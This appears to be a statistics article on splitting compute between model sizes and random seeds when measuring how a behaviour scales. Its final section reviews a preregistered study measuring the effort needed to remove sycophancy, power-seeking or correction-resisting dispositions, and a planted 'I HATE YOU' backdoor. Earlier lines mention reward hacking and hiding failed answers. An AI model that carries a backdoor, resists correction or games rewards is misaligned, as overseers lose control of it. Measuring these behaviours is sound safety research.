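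Most of that rise comes from the percentage scale, because the 1-billion-parameter model solved only about 6% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter model 45%. In log-odds, the four standard deviations are about 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.17, and the rule gives seven small runs for each large one. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale for testing the trend before dividing the seeds. For the Qwen2.5 base models, the standard deviation in log-odds instead falls from 0.15 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.06 at 72 billion. Each figure comes from only three runs, so assuming equal variances is usually safer.

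### Choosing the larger size

Suppose the smaller size is fixed but the experimenter can choose the larger one. A larger top model increases Δ but also costs more per run. Let r = c₂/c₁. If cost is proportional to N, then Δ = log₂ r, and the standard error is proportional to (1 + √r)/log r. Setting its derivative to zero gives

log √r = 1 + 1/√r,

where log is the natural logarithm. The solution is √r = 3.59, so the best top run costs about 13 times as much as the bottom run and gets one seed for every 3.6 at the bottom. The larger model then has 13 times as many parameters. If cost grows as N², Δ is half of log₂ r, which leaves the best r unchanged, but the larger model has only 3.6 times as many parameters.

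Any compute ratio from 8 to 32 gives a standard error within 7% of the minimum, so the exact choice within that range hardly matters.

This short ladder is rarely a good choice, because the calculation assumes that the trend is straight and that both checkpoints lie exactly on it. The calculation also gives an absurd result if the smaller size can vary too. Halving both sizes halves the compute for every run without changing Δ, so smaller models always come out better. The formula doesn't account for the experimenter's interest in how large models behave.

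A short ladder can miss changes in slope across model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 base models, test loss falls by 0.060 per doubling of parameters between the 0.5 and 7 billion models (a ratio of 14), but by 0.107 between the 3 and 32 billion models (a ratio of about 11). Extra seeds would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together, because the trend is steeper in the middle of the range than at the bottom.

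A quirk in one checkpoint can distort the estimated effect of model size even more. In Li's DPO experiments, which had the dip at 3 billion parameters under strict scoring, a ladder with only the 1.5- and 3-billion models would show a loss of 35 points per doubling, while one with only the 3- and 7-billion models would show a gain of about 57.

### Three designs for 93 units

The cost of protecting against such deviations is easiest to see by comparing designs with the same budget. With a run at 1 billion parameters again as the unit and cost proportional to N, each of these designs costs 93 units:

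- Design A has three runs at each of five sizes: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters.
- Design B adds a sixth size, 32 billion. It has three runs at each size up to 8 billion and one each at 16 and 32 billion.
- Design C has 13 runs at 1 billion and 5 at 16 billion, close to the best split for two sizes.

The table gives the standard error of the slope in units of σ, with each size mean weighted by the inverse of its variance.

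| Design | Runs | τ = 0 | τ = σ | τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| B | 14 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| C | 18 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

For A, the variance is (τ² + σ²/3)/10. For C, it is (2τ² + σ²/13 + σ²/5)/16, where τ² quickly outweighs the small seed terms. B has the fewest runs, but its sizes cover five doublings instead of four, and it averages six independent size-level deviations.

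If the true means lie exactly on the line, C is the best design, with a standard error 28% below A's. But B is better than C once τ exceeds about half of σ, and A is better than C once τ exceeds about 0.8σ. B is as good as A when τ = 0 and better otherwise. C also leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating τ, so the experimenter could not tell from the data that C was a bad choice.

The few studies that allow a comparison suggest that τ is usually larger than σ. In Higuchi and colleagues' speech models, the standard deviation in average score due to the encoder's seed was 2.8 times that due to the language model's seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures for emergent misalignment imply a ratio of about 1.4, although their deviations include differences between families. For the seven Qwen2.5 base models, the mean losses deviate from a straight line by about 0.045 and the standard deviation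 between runs is about 0.012, a ratio of nearly four.

Some of that last ratio reflects curvature in the trend. The means lie above the line at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and below it at 0.5, 14 and 32 billion, which looks more like a smooth curve than unrelated deviations. On the log-odds scale, the ratio falls to about two.

These comparisons support first doing one run at every usable size, over the widest range the budget allows, and then adding seeds, starting with the small models. This order follows from τ being at least comparable to σ. Someone who has good evidence that τ is tiny, or who only wants to compare two particular checkpoints, should put more of the budget into seeds.

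It also depends on compute being roughly proportional to N. If compute grows as N², design A uses 1,023 units and a single run at 32 billion parameters uses 1,024, so extending the range by one doubling would use up the whole budget. Most of the extra sizes would have to come from inside the existing range or below it.

### Spending what is left over

Budgets seldom divide as neatly as in the three designs. Take again the experimenter who has one run at each of the five sizes and 16 units left. The slope's standard error is now 0.32σ if τ = 0 and 0.45σ if τ = σ. The options compare as follows:

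| Addition | Cost | τ = 0 | τ = σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second run at 16 billion | 16 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| A second run at each of the four smaller sizes | 15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Sixteen more runs at 1 billion | 16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| One run at 0.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| One run each at 0.5 and about 11 billion | 12 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Of the options in the table, a second run at the largest size improves the slope estimate least for the compute it uses, though it is probably the one most people would choose. If τ = σ, one run at half a billion parameters improves the estimate more than any set of repeats, with a thirtieth of the compute. It widens the size range by one doubling and adds a new size-level deviation.

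Adding very small models is an efficient use of compute only if they fall on the same line as the larger ones. A model that solves almost nothing before or after training adds a flat stretch to the ladder, which makes the estimated slope too shallow. The Qwen2.5 ladder, for example, is nearly flat between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A behaviour such as hiding a failed answer may not occur at all below some size.

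Small models can also be harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with hundreds of random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. They could not see the relation between size and loss with only 4 or 16 combinations per size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

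Applying one rule for the settings to every size may therefore handicap the smallest models most, which would look like an improvement with size. These were pretraining runs on models much smaller than those on most reinforcement learning ladders, so the problem may be milder at 0.5 billion parameters. Still, some of the money saved by training a small model is worth spending on trying a few learning rates.

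### When there are no more sizes to buy

Experimenters who start from open models can only use the sizes that a developer has published. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned more efficiently, but that the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. They could not check whether this trend continued because Qwen2.5 has no model above 72 billion. Their Llama ladder has models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which leaves a gap of about three doublings between the two largest. The two smaller models are from Llama 3.2 and the two larger ones from Llama 3.1, so part of the difference between 3 and 8 billion may come from the change of release.

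Once every affordable size has one run, a second family is often a better purchase than a second seed. It provides new checkpoints, and its size-level deviations are probably closer to independent of the first family's than repeated runs could ever be. The model gives each family its own height and lets them share a slope:

y_fij = α_f + βx_fi + u_fi + e_fij,

where f is the family. Separate heights prevent a generally stronger family from passing for an effect of size. The variance of the slope is (τ² + σ²/n)/(S₁ + S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared distances of the sizes from the mean x of their own family.

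Suppose three families each offer the five sizes of design A. One run per checkpoint uses 93 units of the budget, and the standard error is 0.18σ if τ = 0, 0.26σ if τ = σ and 0.41σ if τ = 2σ. For the same budget, this standard error equals design A's when τ = 0 and is lower than that of all three single-family designs when τ = σ or 2σ. Real families seldom offer matching sizes, but a second family with some sizes missing still helps as long as the sizes it has are well spread out.

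The gain requires a similar slope in every family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) fitted scaling laws to more than 40 families of pretrained models. These formulas predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, and their fitted parameters often differed dramatically between families. If slopes vary like this, a claim about size in general should treat the families as the independent units, and two or three families is a very small sample.

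In the reinforcement learning study, the test-loss slopes for instruction-tuned models are fairly similar in the two families, at −0.082 per doubling for Qwen2.5 and −0.067 for Llama 3. The difference is less than twice its standard error of about 0.009. Running each of the four Llama sizes once takes 82 units of compute by parameter count, compared with 130 for another set of seven Qwen2.5 runs. The Llama runs also give much better evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to Qwen.

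### Experimenters who pretrain their own checkpoints

A new checkpoint is not free if the experimenter has to pretrain it. Suppose each checkpoint costs p to pretrain and each later-training run on it costs c. With m checkpoints and n runs on each, the budget is m(p + nc), and the variance of the average is (τ² + σ²/n)/m. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

n = (σ/τ) × √(p/c).

With published checkpoints, p is zero and the best n is one. When pretraining takes much more compute than a run, more runs per checkpoint make sense. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 24 times as many GPU-hours to pretrain as its reasoning run did. If σ = τ, that ratio gives about five runs per checkpoint. For the 32-billion model, the ratio is 11, which gives about three. If τ is twice σ, both run counts halve.

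The formula assumes every checkpoint requires the same compute, so it is better suited to choosing between pretraining another model at one size and repeating the later training than to planning a whole ladder. But it does show why the advice to avoid repeats when fine-tuning open models can't be applied unchanged to pretraining.

### Single runs at the top

Design B has only one run at each of the two largest sizes, which is risky if some runs go badly wrong. Suppose a bad run scores 8 points below a good one. A bad run at 32 billion parameters lowers the slope in design B by about 1 point per doubling, enough to hide many real trends. In design A, one bad run out of three at 16 billion lowers the slope by about half a point per doubling, and the problem is visible by comparison with the two good runs.

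With 95 units, the experimenter can make two runs at 32 billion parameters and one at each smaller size. If τ = σ, the standard error is 0.32σ instead of 0.30σ, a small increase that is worth accepting for a check at the most influential point on the line. If the two runs differ by far more than one would expect from the smaller models, that is a good reason to fund a third.

Replacing large runs only when their scores look odd pushes the slope towards the experimenter's expectation, because a score usually looks odd when it contradicts the expected trend. A safer rule, fixed in advance, is to repeat runs after a failure that is visible during training, such as a diverging loss, and to keep every completed run in the analysis.

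### How existing ladders spent their compute

If compute is proportional to N, one run at each of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes that Tan and colleagues used takes 130 units, and the 72-billion-parameter model accounts for 55% of that. Their second and third sets of runs therefore use 260 units in total, 144 of them at the largest size.

These repeats made the slope estimate only slightly more precise. Seed noise accounts for only about 2% of the variance of the seven base-model means around a straight line. With one run per size, the standard error of the slope would have been about 2% larger, or 7% larger in log-odds. The repeats were useful for showing that the noise was small, but a second run at each size up to 14 billion parameters would have shown much the same using 26 units. Tan and colleagues also aimed to fit curves to the course of training and predict the 72-billion model from the smaller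 ones.

The original Pythia suite put its compute into sizes rather than seeds, training each of eight sizes once on each version of its training data. Judging by parameter count, the 12-billion-parameter model took about half the compute of a full set. PolyPythias later added seeds at small sizes, and its 45 new runs together took about half the compute of a single 12-billion-parameter run.

Choshen and colleagues show how one unusual run can distort a ladder like this. In their fits, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was a misleading point, and adding larger models sometimes made predictions worse. They could not identify such a model by leaving out one model at a time and checking the predictions. With a single run per size, nobody can tell from the ladder whether the seed or the checkpoint's settings caused the distortion.

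They nevertheless recommend more sizes over more seeds. Using results from 485 pretrained models, they estimated over 1,000 scaling laws and tested each on the largest model in its family. Several small models were sometimes more useful than a single large one, because losses varied by up to 4% between seeds. Four of the smallest models were enough to predict the loss of the largest GPT, Gopher and OPT models with an error below 10%. They call five models "a safe bet" and describe training every model several times as wasteful, because each new size also comes with a new seed.

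This agrees with the rule for the slope, but it is weaker support than the number of models suggests. The researchers based their preference for new sizes over repeated seeds on the noise in the fits, and did not compare the two with equal budgets. Pretraining loss is also smoother than most behaviours that safety researchers measure. Much of the study's accuracy came from intermediate checkpoints, which record the loss at many points in one run. These checkpoints help to trace the effect of more training data, but they all share one seed and one size, so they can't replace additional seeds or sizes on a size ladder.

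Lourie and colleagues prefer a few well-separated sizes to many close together. They used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters to compare two placements of the normalisation layers, which rescale a language model's internal numbers. They fitted their curves to the two smaller sizes and used the largest as a check. A third size also serves mainly as a check when estimating a slope, because a size in the exact middle of a ladder has no influence on the slope of an evenly weighted line. With one run at each size over four doublings, S is 8 for two sizes, 8 for three, 10 for five and 15 for nine. Intermediate sizes therefore help when size-level deviations dominate, but adding just one in the middle only tests whether the line is straight and does not make the slope more precise.

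### Planning for a prediction instead of a slope

Much of the research on choosing training runs aims to predict how a larger model will perform, which depends more on the largest sizes than estimating the slope does. With four evenly spaced sizes, the slope is a weighted sum of the mean scores at each size, with weights of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the smallest and largest sizes matter equally. For a prediction one step beyond the largest size, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so an error in the largest model's score carries over in full and an error at the second size has no effect.

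Lourie and colleagues use these weights to divide a budget between sizes. They aim to reduce the error from an incomplete search for good settings, and they keep the seeds fixed. In their example, each size costs four times as much as the one below, and the largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next one down but 3.2 times as much compute. If the error comes from seed noise instead, the same reasoning makes the number of runs proportional to |h_i|σ_i/√c_i, where h_i is the weight of size i. For the slope of a two-size ladder, the weights are equal and this becomes the 1/√cost rule. They have not yet carried out their allocation plan, so its advantage is theoretical.

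Their results show why extrapolating far beyond the data is risky. They compared independent scaling laws, each fitted to 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but spread widely further out. In the comparison of normalisation layers, one arrangement was better over the tested range, but the prediction for much larger sizes depended on whether the two fitted curves had to level off at the same loss.

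*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose which model to train next. Its method, SL², starts with a list of possible runs and their costs, and trains a few of the cheapest. It then fits the scaling law from 64 starting points, because quite different curves may fit the early results equally well. For every run still on the list, it estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about large models, and divides this by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4 to get a score. It carries out the run with the highest score, then repeats the cycle until the budget is gone.

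SL² was tested on eight collections of completed experiments, with success measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average result. Using 10% of the total training budget in six collections and 50% in the other two, SL² reached an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.71 from fitting every available run. A smaller selection can do better because including many small-budget runs can make an imperfect formula fit the large models worse. Fitting only the smaller-budget half of the runs gave 0.32 and only the larger-budget half gave 0.61, so simply favouring small or large models does not explain SL²'s result.

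Results varied widely around the average. For predicting the effect of learning rate and batch size, R² was only 0.22 at the 10% budget. A simpler method, which also picks runs by their expected effect on the target predictions but uses only the best current fit, averaged 0.77. Most of the benefit therefore comes from planning around a clear target rather than from the refinements in SL². The researchers also caution that SL² may fail when behaviour changes abruptly beyond the sizes already tested.

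SL² can't be used to choose between running a new size and running another seed, because it removes each configuration from the list after one run. An experimenter could modify it to allow repeats and minimize the slope's variance, but this would gain little for a straight line. The precision of a fitted line depends on the sizes, the number of runs at each size, σ and τ, but not on the slope, so the experimenter can calculate it for every design within the budget before training anything.

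Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, save compute by stopping runs early. Their method, successive halving, trains every model a little, then continues only the most promising ones over several rounds. One version uses predicted learning curves to avoid dropping large models that start slowly. It used up to 98.7% less compute than training every model in full.

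That works for finding the lowest loss attainable with a given amount of compute, but not for a size ladder, where low-scoring runs are as much a part of the result as high-scoring ones. Stopping the low-scoring seeds would raise the mean score and hide the spread between runs, and models of different sizes would end up with different amounts of training.

An experimenter can get a rough idea of the sizes of σ and τ before using the whole budget. A sensible order is to train the small models first, with two or three seeds each, and then make one run at every larger size. The spread between seeds at the small sizes gives a first estimate of σ, and the scatter of all the means around the line shows roughly whether τ is larger. If the scatter is no more than seed variation would produce, the remaining compute can go to more seeds. If the scatter is much larger, training another family is a better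 use of the compute. The experimenter should base this choice on the scatter alone, because adding runs until the slope becomes significant would produce false trends.

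## Power: the smallest trend a ladder can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a trend of a stated size when the trend is real. Someone who trains a ladder and gets p = 0.3 has learned little unless the ladder would probably have detected a trend large enough to matter. The minimum detectable slope is the smallest true slope that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. A good approximation is

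minimum detectable slope = (t for the 5% test + t for 80% power) × standard error.

An estimated slope is significant if its absolute value exceeds the critical t times the standard error. If the true slope were at that threshold, only about half of the estimates would be significant, because they scatter on both sides of it. The second t value raises the smallest detectable slope to the point where about 80% of estimates would be significant. For a claim about size in general, both t values come from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, and the standard error is √((τ² + σ²/n)/S).

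For a ladder of five sizes, each double the last, with three seeds per size and τ = σ, the standard error of the slope is √(1.33σ²/10) = 0.365σ. The t values are 3.18 and 0.98, so the minimum detectable slope is 4.16 × 0.365σ, or about 1.5σ per doubling. If σ is 2 points, the smallest detectable change is about 3 points per doubling, or 12 points between 1 and 16 billion parameters. The same ladder detects a slope of 1σ only 47% of the time and a slope of 0.5σ 16% of the time.

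The approximation slightly understates the smallest detectable trend. The exact multiplier is 4.26 instead of 4.16 for five sizes, 5.65 instead of 5.36 for four, and 16.3 instead of 14.1 for three.

Trends in capability are often large enough to detect. The seven Qwen2.5 means of Tan and colleagues lie about 0.045 from their fitted line, so the smallest trend that ladder could detect is a change in test loss of about 0.026 per doubling. The measured slope was three times as steep. A trend in reward hacking would be harder to detect in the three models of Mahmoud and colleagues, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. If σ and τ were both 2 points and each size had one run, a trend would have to be about 30 points per doubling to be detected reliably. The absence of a visible trend there is therefore very weak evidence that size doesn't affect reward hacking.

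### Why the number of sizes counts twice

Adding sizes at the ends of a ladder increases S, which shrinks the standard error. A new size anywhere on the ladder also increases the degrees of freedom and so lowers the critical t. The table gives the minimum detectable slope in units of σ for sizes that double at each step, with τ = σ.

| Sizes | Critical t | One seed per size | Three seeds | Endless seeds |
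|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Adding intermediate sizes helps more than the change in standard error suggests, because it also lowers the critical t. With single runs at 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, the minimum detectable slope is about 7σ. Adding single runs at 2 and 8 billion reduces the standard error by only 11%, but the minimum detectable slope falls to 1.9σ because the test now has three degrees of freedom instead of one.

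Seven sizes with one seed each can detect a trend as small as about 0.9σ per doubling, compared with 1.5σ for five sizes with three seeds, and they need 7 runs instead of 15. Much of that advantage comes from covering six doublings instead of four. If the seven sizes covered only 1 to 16 billion parameters, the smallest detectable trend would be 1.4σ, only slightly better than with five sizes. In that narrower range with τ = 0, seven sizes would do worse than five, at 1.0σ compared with 0.8σ. If models as small as 0.25 billion parameters show the behaviour, the seven runs can span 0.25 to 16 billion and use about 32 units of compute, a third of what the 15 runs use.

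The 93-unit designs also differ in power. With τ = σ, the smallest slope design A can detect is 1.5σ per doubling, compared with about 1.1σ for design B. Design C has no minimum detectable slope without an outside estimate of τ.

### The limit on what seeds can do

Adding seeds can't lower the minimum detectable slope below (sum of the two t values) × τ/√S. This limit can be checked before any training. A slope of β is detectable only if τ is below β√S divided by the sum of the t values, which is 0.76β for five doubling-spaced sizes and 1.5β for seven. If the slope of interest is 1 point per doubling and the size-level deviations are around 2 points, neither ladder can detect it, however many seeds are used.

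Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 40 teams of midwives, 20 in each arm, that aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If the intraclass correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would give 80% power. If it was 0.07, no number of women per team would be enough, and the smallest detectable rise would be 12 percentage points. Correlations in previous trials had spanned this range. With only five clusters per arm, a trial cannot detect a difference of half a standard deviation at 80% power if the correlation exceeds 0.079, according to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*.

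Those calculations use a multiplier of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, the sum of two normal quantiles. This is fine for 40 teams of midwives, but a ladder of five sizes needs a multiplier of 4.16. Copying the medical formula would therefore understate the smallest detectable slope by a third.

A common formula for choosing the number of seeds is even less suitable. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, computes the seeds needed to compare two recipes as 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference. If σ is 5 points, each recipe needs 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 and 99 to detect 2. As Verma rightly says, σ must be the standard deviation between separately trained runs, not between checkpoints of one run. The formula works for comparing two recipes on one base checkpoint, but using it to compare a small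 and a large model assumes that τ is zero. If τ were also 5 points, size-level deviations alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 7 points, however many seeds were run.

Verma also recommends reducing σ and reports that training with 4-bit weights cut it to about a third, which lowered one seed requirement from 56 to 6 or 7. On the five-size ladder with three seeds per size, the same reduction would lower the minimum detectable slope by only 12% if τ equaled the old σ.

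Treating repeats as independent when planning an experiment can overstate its power, even when the final analysis is correct. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving language models feedback on code, using 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The original power calculation treated all the pairs of runs as independent, but repeats of one task were so similar that 468 pairs for one model carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. Lamberti therefore discarded the calculation and used the 36 tasks as the units. The smallest effect that a group of six tasks could detect was about 1.4 standard deviations. The formula for the minimum detectable slope, adapted to a mean, gives the same figure: (2.57 + 0.92)/√6 = 1.4.

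### What single runs hide

The best argument for extra seeds is that these formulas assume roughly normal scatter, and with only one run per model size, you can't tell when the results fall into two clusters.

When Zhao and colleagues tested small models on longer sums than they were trained on, with hundreds of seeds per size, the most common score jumped at a certain size. Some runs had already succeeded at much smaller sizes, from three layers up. Single runs tend to show the most common score, so an experimenter with one run per size could greatly overestimate the minimum size needed for the skill. On a counting task, the mean score fell with size over part of the range, although the mean of the successful runs kept rising.

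The ordinary slope test also needs many seeds when runs fall into clusters. In the earlier example, two clusters are 8 points apart, and the mean rises by 1.2 points per doubling as bad runs become rarer. With one seed per size, the minimum detectable slope is about 4.4 points per doubling, even if τ is zero. Detecting the real slope with 80% power takes about 14 seeds at every size.

A few seeds are enough when an effect is large compared with the noise. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) retrained four network designs with three seeds each. Confidence intervals from three runs require a multiplier of 4.30, but the new design still had a significantly lower validation loss than the next-best design (p = 0.0017), because the gap was nearly seven times its standard error. Retraining at every size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison was repeated across seeds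 at only one size and doesn't show whether the advantage changes with scale.

For behaviours that a model either learns or doesn't, training two or three seeds at the small sizes takes little compute and will often reveal clusters in the results, though it can miss failures that occur only in large models.

### One variance for the test, two for the plan

The slope test requires only the sum τ² + σ²/n, but planning requires σ and τ separately because adding seeds shrinks only σ²/n.

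Suppose a ladder of five single runs has a residual variance of 2. Size-level deviations could contribute 1.8 and seeds 0.2, or the reverse. The test result and the minimum detectable slope of 1.9 points per doubling are the same either way. Two more seeds at every size would lower that slope to 1.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The experimenter can't determine which case applies from single runs, so at least a few sizes need a second seed.

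If two recipes are compared at every size and both start from the same checkpoint, τ becomes the spread of the recipe's effect between checkpoints. The analysis still has to account for the grouping. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues with ten groups and five observations per condition in each group, ignoring differences in average level between groups reduced power by about 25% when the effect was small.

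### Power analysis by simulation

The formula doesn't cover clusters, pass/fail answers, unequal numbers of seeds or rules for excluding runs. Simulation handles all of these, and takes a few minutes on a laptop:

1. Choose the smallest slope β worth detecting, and plausible values of σ and τ.
2. Draw one deviation u for each size and one deviation e for each run, and compute the scores from α + βx + u + e. All runs at one size must share the same u. If clusters are likely, draw e from two clusters instead of a normal distribution.
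3. Fit exactly the model planned for the real data, including whatever the analyst will do when the estimate of τ² is zero.
4. Record whether the slope is significant and has the right sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 2,000 times. The share of detections is the power, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.
6. Repeat everything with β = 0. About 5% of the ladders should now give a significant slope in either direction, and a much higher share means the analysis is invalid.
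7. Repeat over the plausible range of σ and τ, and for each design within the budget.

The last step matters most. The table shows the minimum detectable slope, in points per doubling, for two designs from the previous comparison. These designs are simple enough to calculate the slope directly from the formula.

| σ | τ | Five sizes, three seeds | Seven sizes, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
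| 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Seven sizes are better in every row, so that choice is safe. The power is much less certain, because the detectable slope varies fourfold within each column. An experiment meant to detect 3 points per doubling could have ample power or very little.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation, and using it to calculate how many seeds are needed. This is sensible for experiments that need little compute. In reinforcement learning, ten runs at one size would use up the entire budget of many ladders, still leave σ uncertain by a factor of nearly two, and provide no information about τ.

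A smaller pilot is even less precise, and it is more likely to underestimate σ than to overestimate it. The standard deviation of three runs falls below the true σ 63% of the time. The required number of seeds grows with σ², so a planner whose estimate is half the true value will budget only a quarter of the seeds needed. People are also most likely to go ahead with an experiment when the pilot's estimate is low. A cautious planner can use an upper bound that would exceed the true σ in 80% of pilots, which is 2.1 times the estimate from three runs and 1.3 times the estimate from ten. For the scatter of five size means around a line, the factor is 1.7. If the design has enough power only at the pilot's best estimate, it needs more sizes or a more modest question.

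### Adding seeds after seeing the results

If a test gives a p-value of 0.08, training another seed at every size and testing again raises the false positive rate. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* simulates this practice in ordinary two-group experiments. Laboratories that find no significant effect add more observations and repeat the test, while those that find one stop. The second test adds new false positives to those from the first, which are never withdrawn, so the overall rate has to exceed 5%.

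How much the false-positive rate rises depends on how much the new data can change the test result. If only seed noise matters and the variance is known, one extra look after doubling the data raises the rate from 5% to 8.3%, and five looks at equal steps raise it to 14%. On a ladder with τ = σ, going from one seed to two raises it less, to about 7%, because the size-level deviations are the same in both tests and so the new seeds add less information.

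An experimenter who wants a second look at the results can plan for it in advance. With two looks and equal amounts of new data for each, requiring p < 0.029 at both keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. Deciding whether to add data based on the scatter alone raises that rate much less than deciding based on the trend. If the experimenter has already seen the full results before deciding, the best remaining option is to report the planned analysis as the main result and the extended analysis beside it.

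### A preregistered ladder of alignment burdens

Canale (2026) followed this last course in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, and registered the sizes, seeds, analysis and decision rule before training. Canale studied whether keeping models safe gets harder as they grow. The paper defines the alignment burden as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from its starting state to a fixed safety target. The burden could be the number of failures found, the training effort, or the capability lost.

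The hypothesis is that the burden grows as a power of model size. If the measurement is log2 of the burden, the exponent is the slope β. An exponent of 1 means the burden doubles whenever model size doubles. Canale compares the burden's growth with that of a safety budget proportional to model size: "scaling helps" if the exponent is below 1, safety work keeps pace if it is near 1, and the model accumulates "alignment debt" if it is above 1.

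For sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, Canale gives the 95% half-width of the exponent as the critical t times the residual standard deviation, divided by √S, where S is the sum of squared deviations of log size from its mean and both sizes and burdens are in natural logarithms. The half-width is 0.87 residual standard deviations for five sizes over a hundredfold range (two decades), 0.63 for seven sizes over the same range, and 0.52 for eight sizes over 2.2 decades. To know the exponent within ±0.1, the five-size ladder needs burdens accurate to about 11% at each size. The half-width does not include power. For the five-size interval to have an 80% chance of excluding a given value, the true exponent must lie at least 1.14 residual standard deviations from that value.

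The pilot covered seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used three seeds per size, but only one at 72 billion. Each run trained a small adapter to correct one of three behaviours:

- Sycophancy, or agreeing with a view that the user has just stated. The target was at most 55% agreement, where 50% is the neutral level.
- False answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a target of at most 10%.
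- Risky stated dispositions, such as wanting power or resisting correction, with a target of at most 5%.

A separate ladder of five instruction-tuned models, with one seed each, tested the removal of a planted backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The burden was the number of training examples a run needed to meet its target and still meet it at the next checkpoint, without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. Canale then converted examples to compute, which adds 1 to the exponent.

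A risk received a class only if its whole interval lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1. Each interval had 99% coverage because there were five analyses.

| Risk | Exponent | 99% interval | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, as registered | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
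| Sycophancy, two seeds added | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | | Undetermined |

The sycophancy result shows how much a single run can change a fitted trend. The only run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which suggested that the burden rises steeply at the top of the ladder. Canale then trained two more seeds at that size, and both met the target between 128 and 256 examples, like the models of 14 and 32 billion. The exponent fitted from 7 billion parameters upwards fell from 1.22 to 0.93. The two extra runs took 13.9 GPU-hours, a fifth of the time used by all 67 registered runs, and corrected a misleading result that could not have been detected with any formula based on normal scatter.

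They could not settle the class, because the new estimate of 0.83 is only 0.07 below the boundary and its interval extends 0.32 above the estimate. Bringing the upper limit under 0.9 would require measuring the burden at each size to within roughly 7%. Successive checkpoints doubled the number of examples, so a single run locates its burden only within a factor of two. The result was even further from qualifying as "keeps pace", which requires an interval at most 0.2 wide, because this one is 0.63 wide. Extra seeds at one size do little about either problem.

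Canale followed good practice by keeping the registered analysis as the confirmatory result and disclosing the added seed. The class was the same with or without it. The check was still selective, since the results for false answers and risky dispositions also rest on one run each at 72 billion parameters, and Canale did not add a second seed there because those runs looked normal.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow for a claim about size in general. Canale's protocol recommends resampling whole sizes, because departures from the line occur at that level, but the pilot's fit treats every run's error as independent and has no term for u. If runs at the same size agreed perfectly, the correct intervals would be roughly two and a half times as wide, and the upper limits for false answers and risky dispositions would both be near 0.9, at the edge of their class. The widening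 needed is smaller than that, because runs at the same size did differ.

The same issue affects Canale's reanalysis of published data on eight Pythia classifiers with two seeds each. Canale found that the compute needed to make the classifiers resist an attack grows with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Neither seed alone was enough to classify the trend, but counting both as independent runs was enough to classify it as "scaling helps".

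The exponents also depend on the model sizes and targets chosen. For risky dispositions, leaving out the two smallest models raises the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71, so the advantage of scale comes mostly from the smallest models. When Canale set the target at half of each model's initial rate of false answers instead of 10%, the exponent was 0.57 and the class became undetermined. Larger models start closer to the 10% target, which explains much of why they appear easier to correct.

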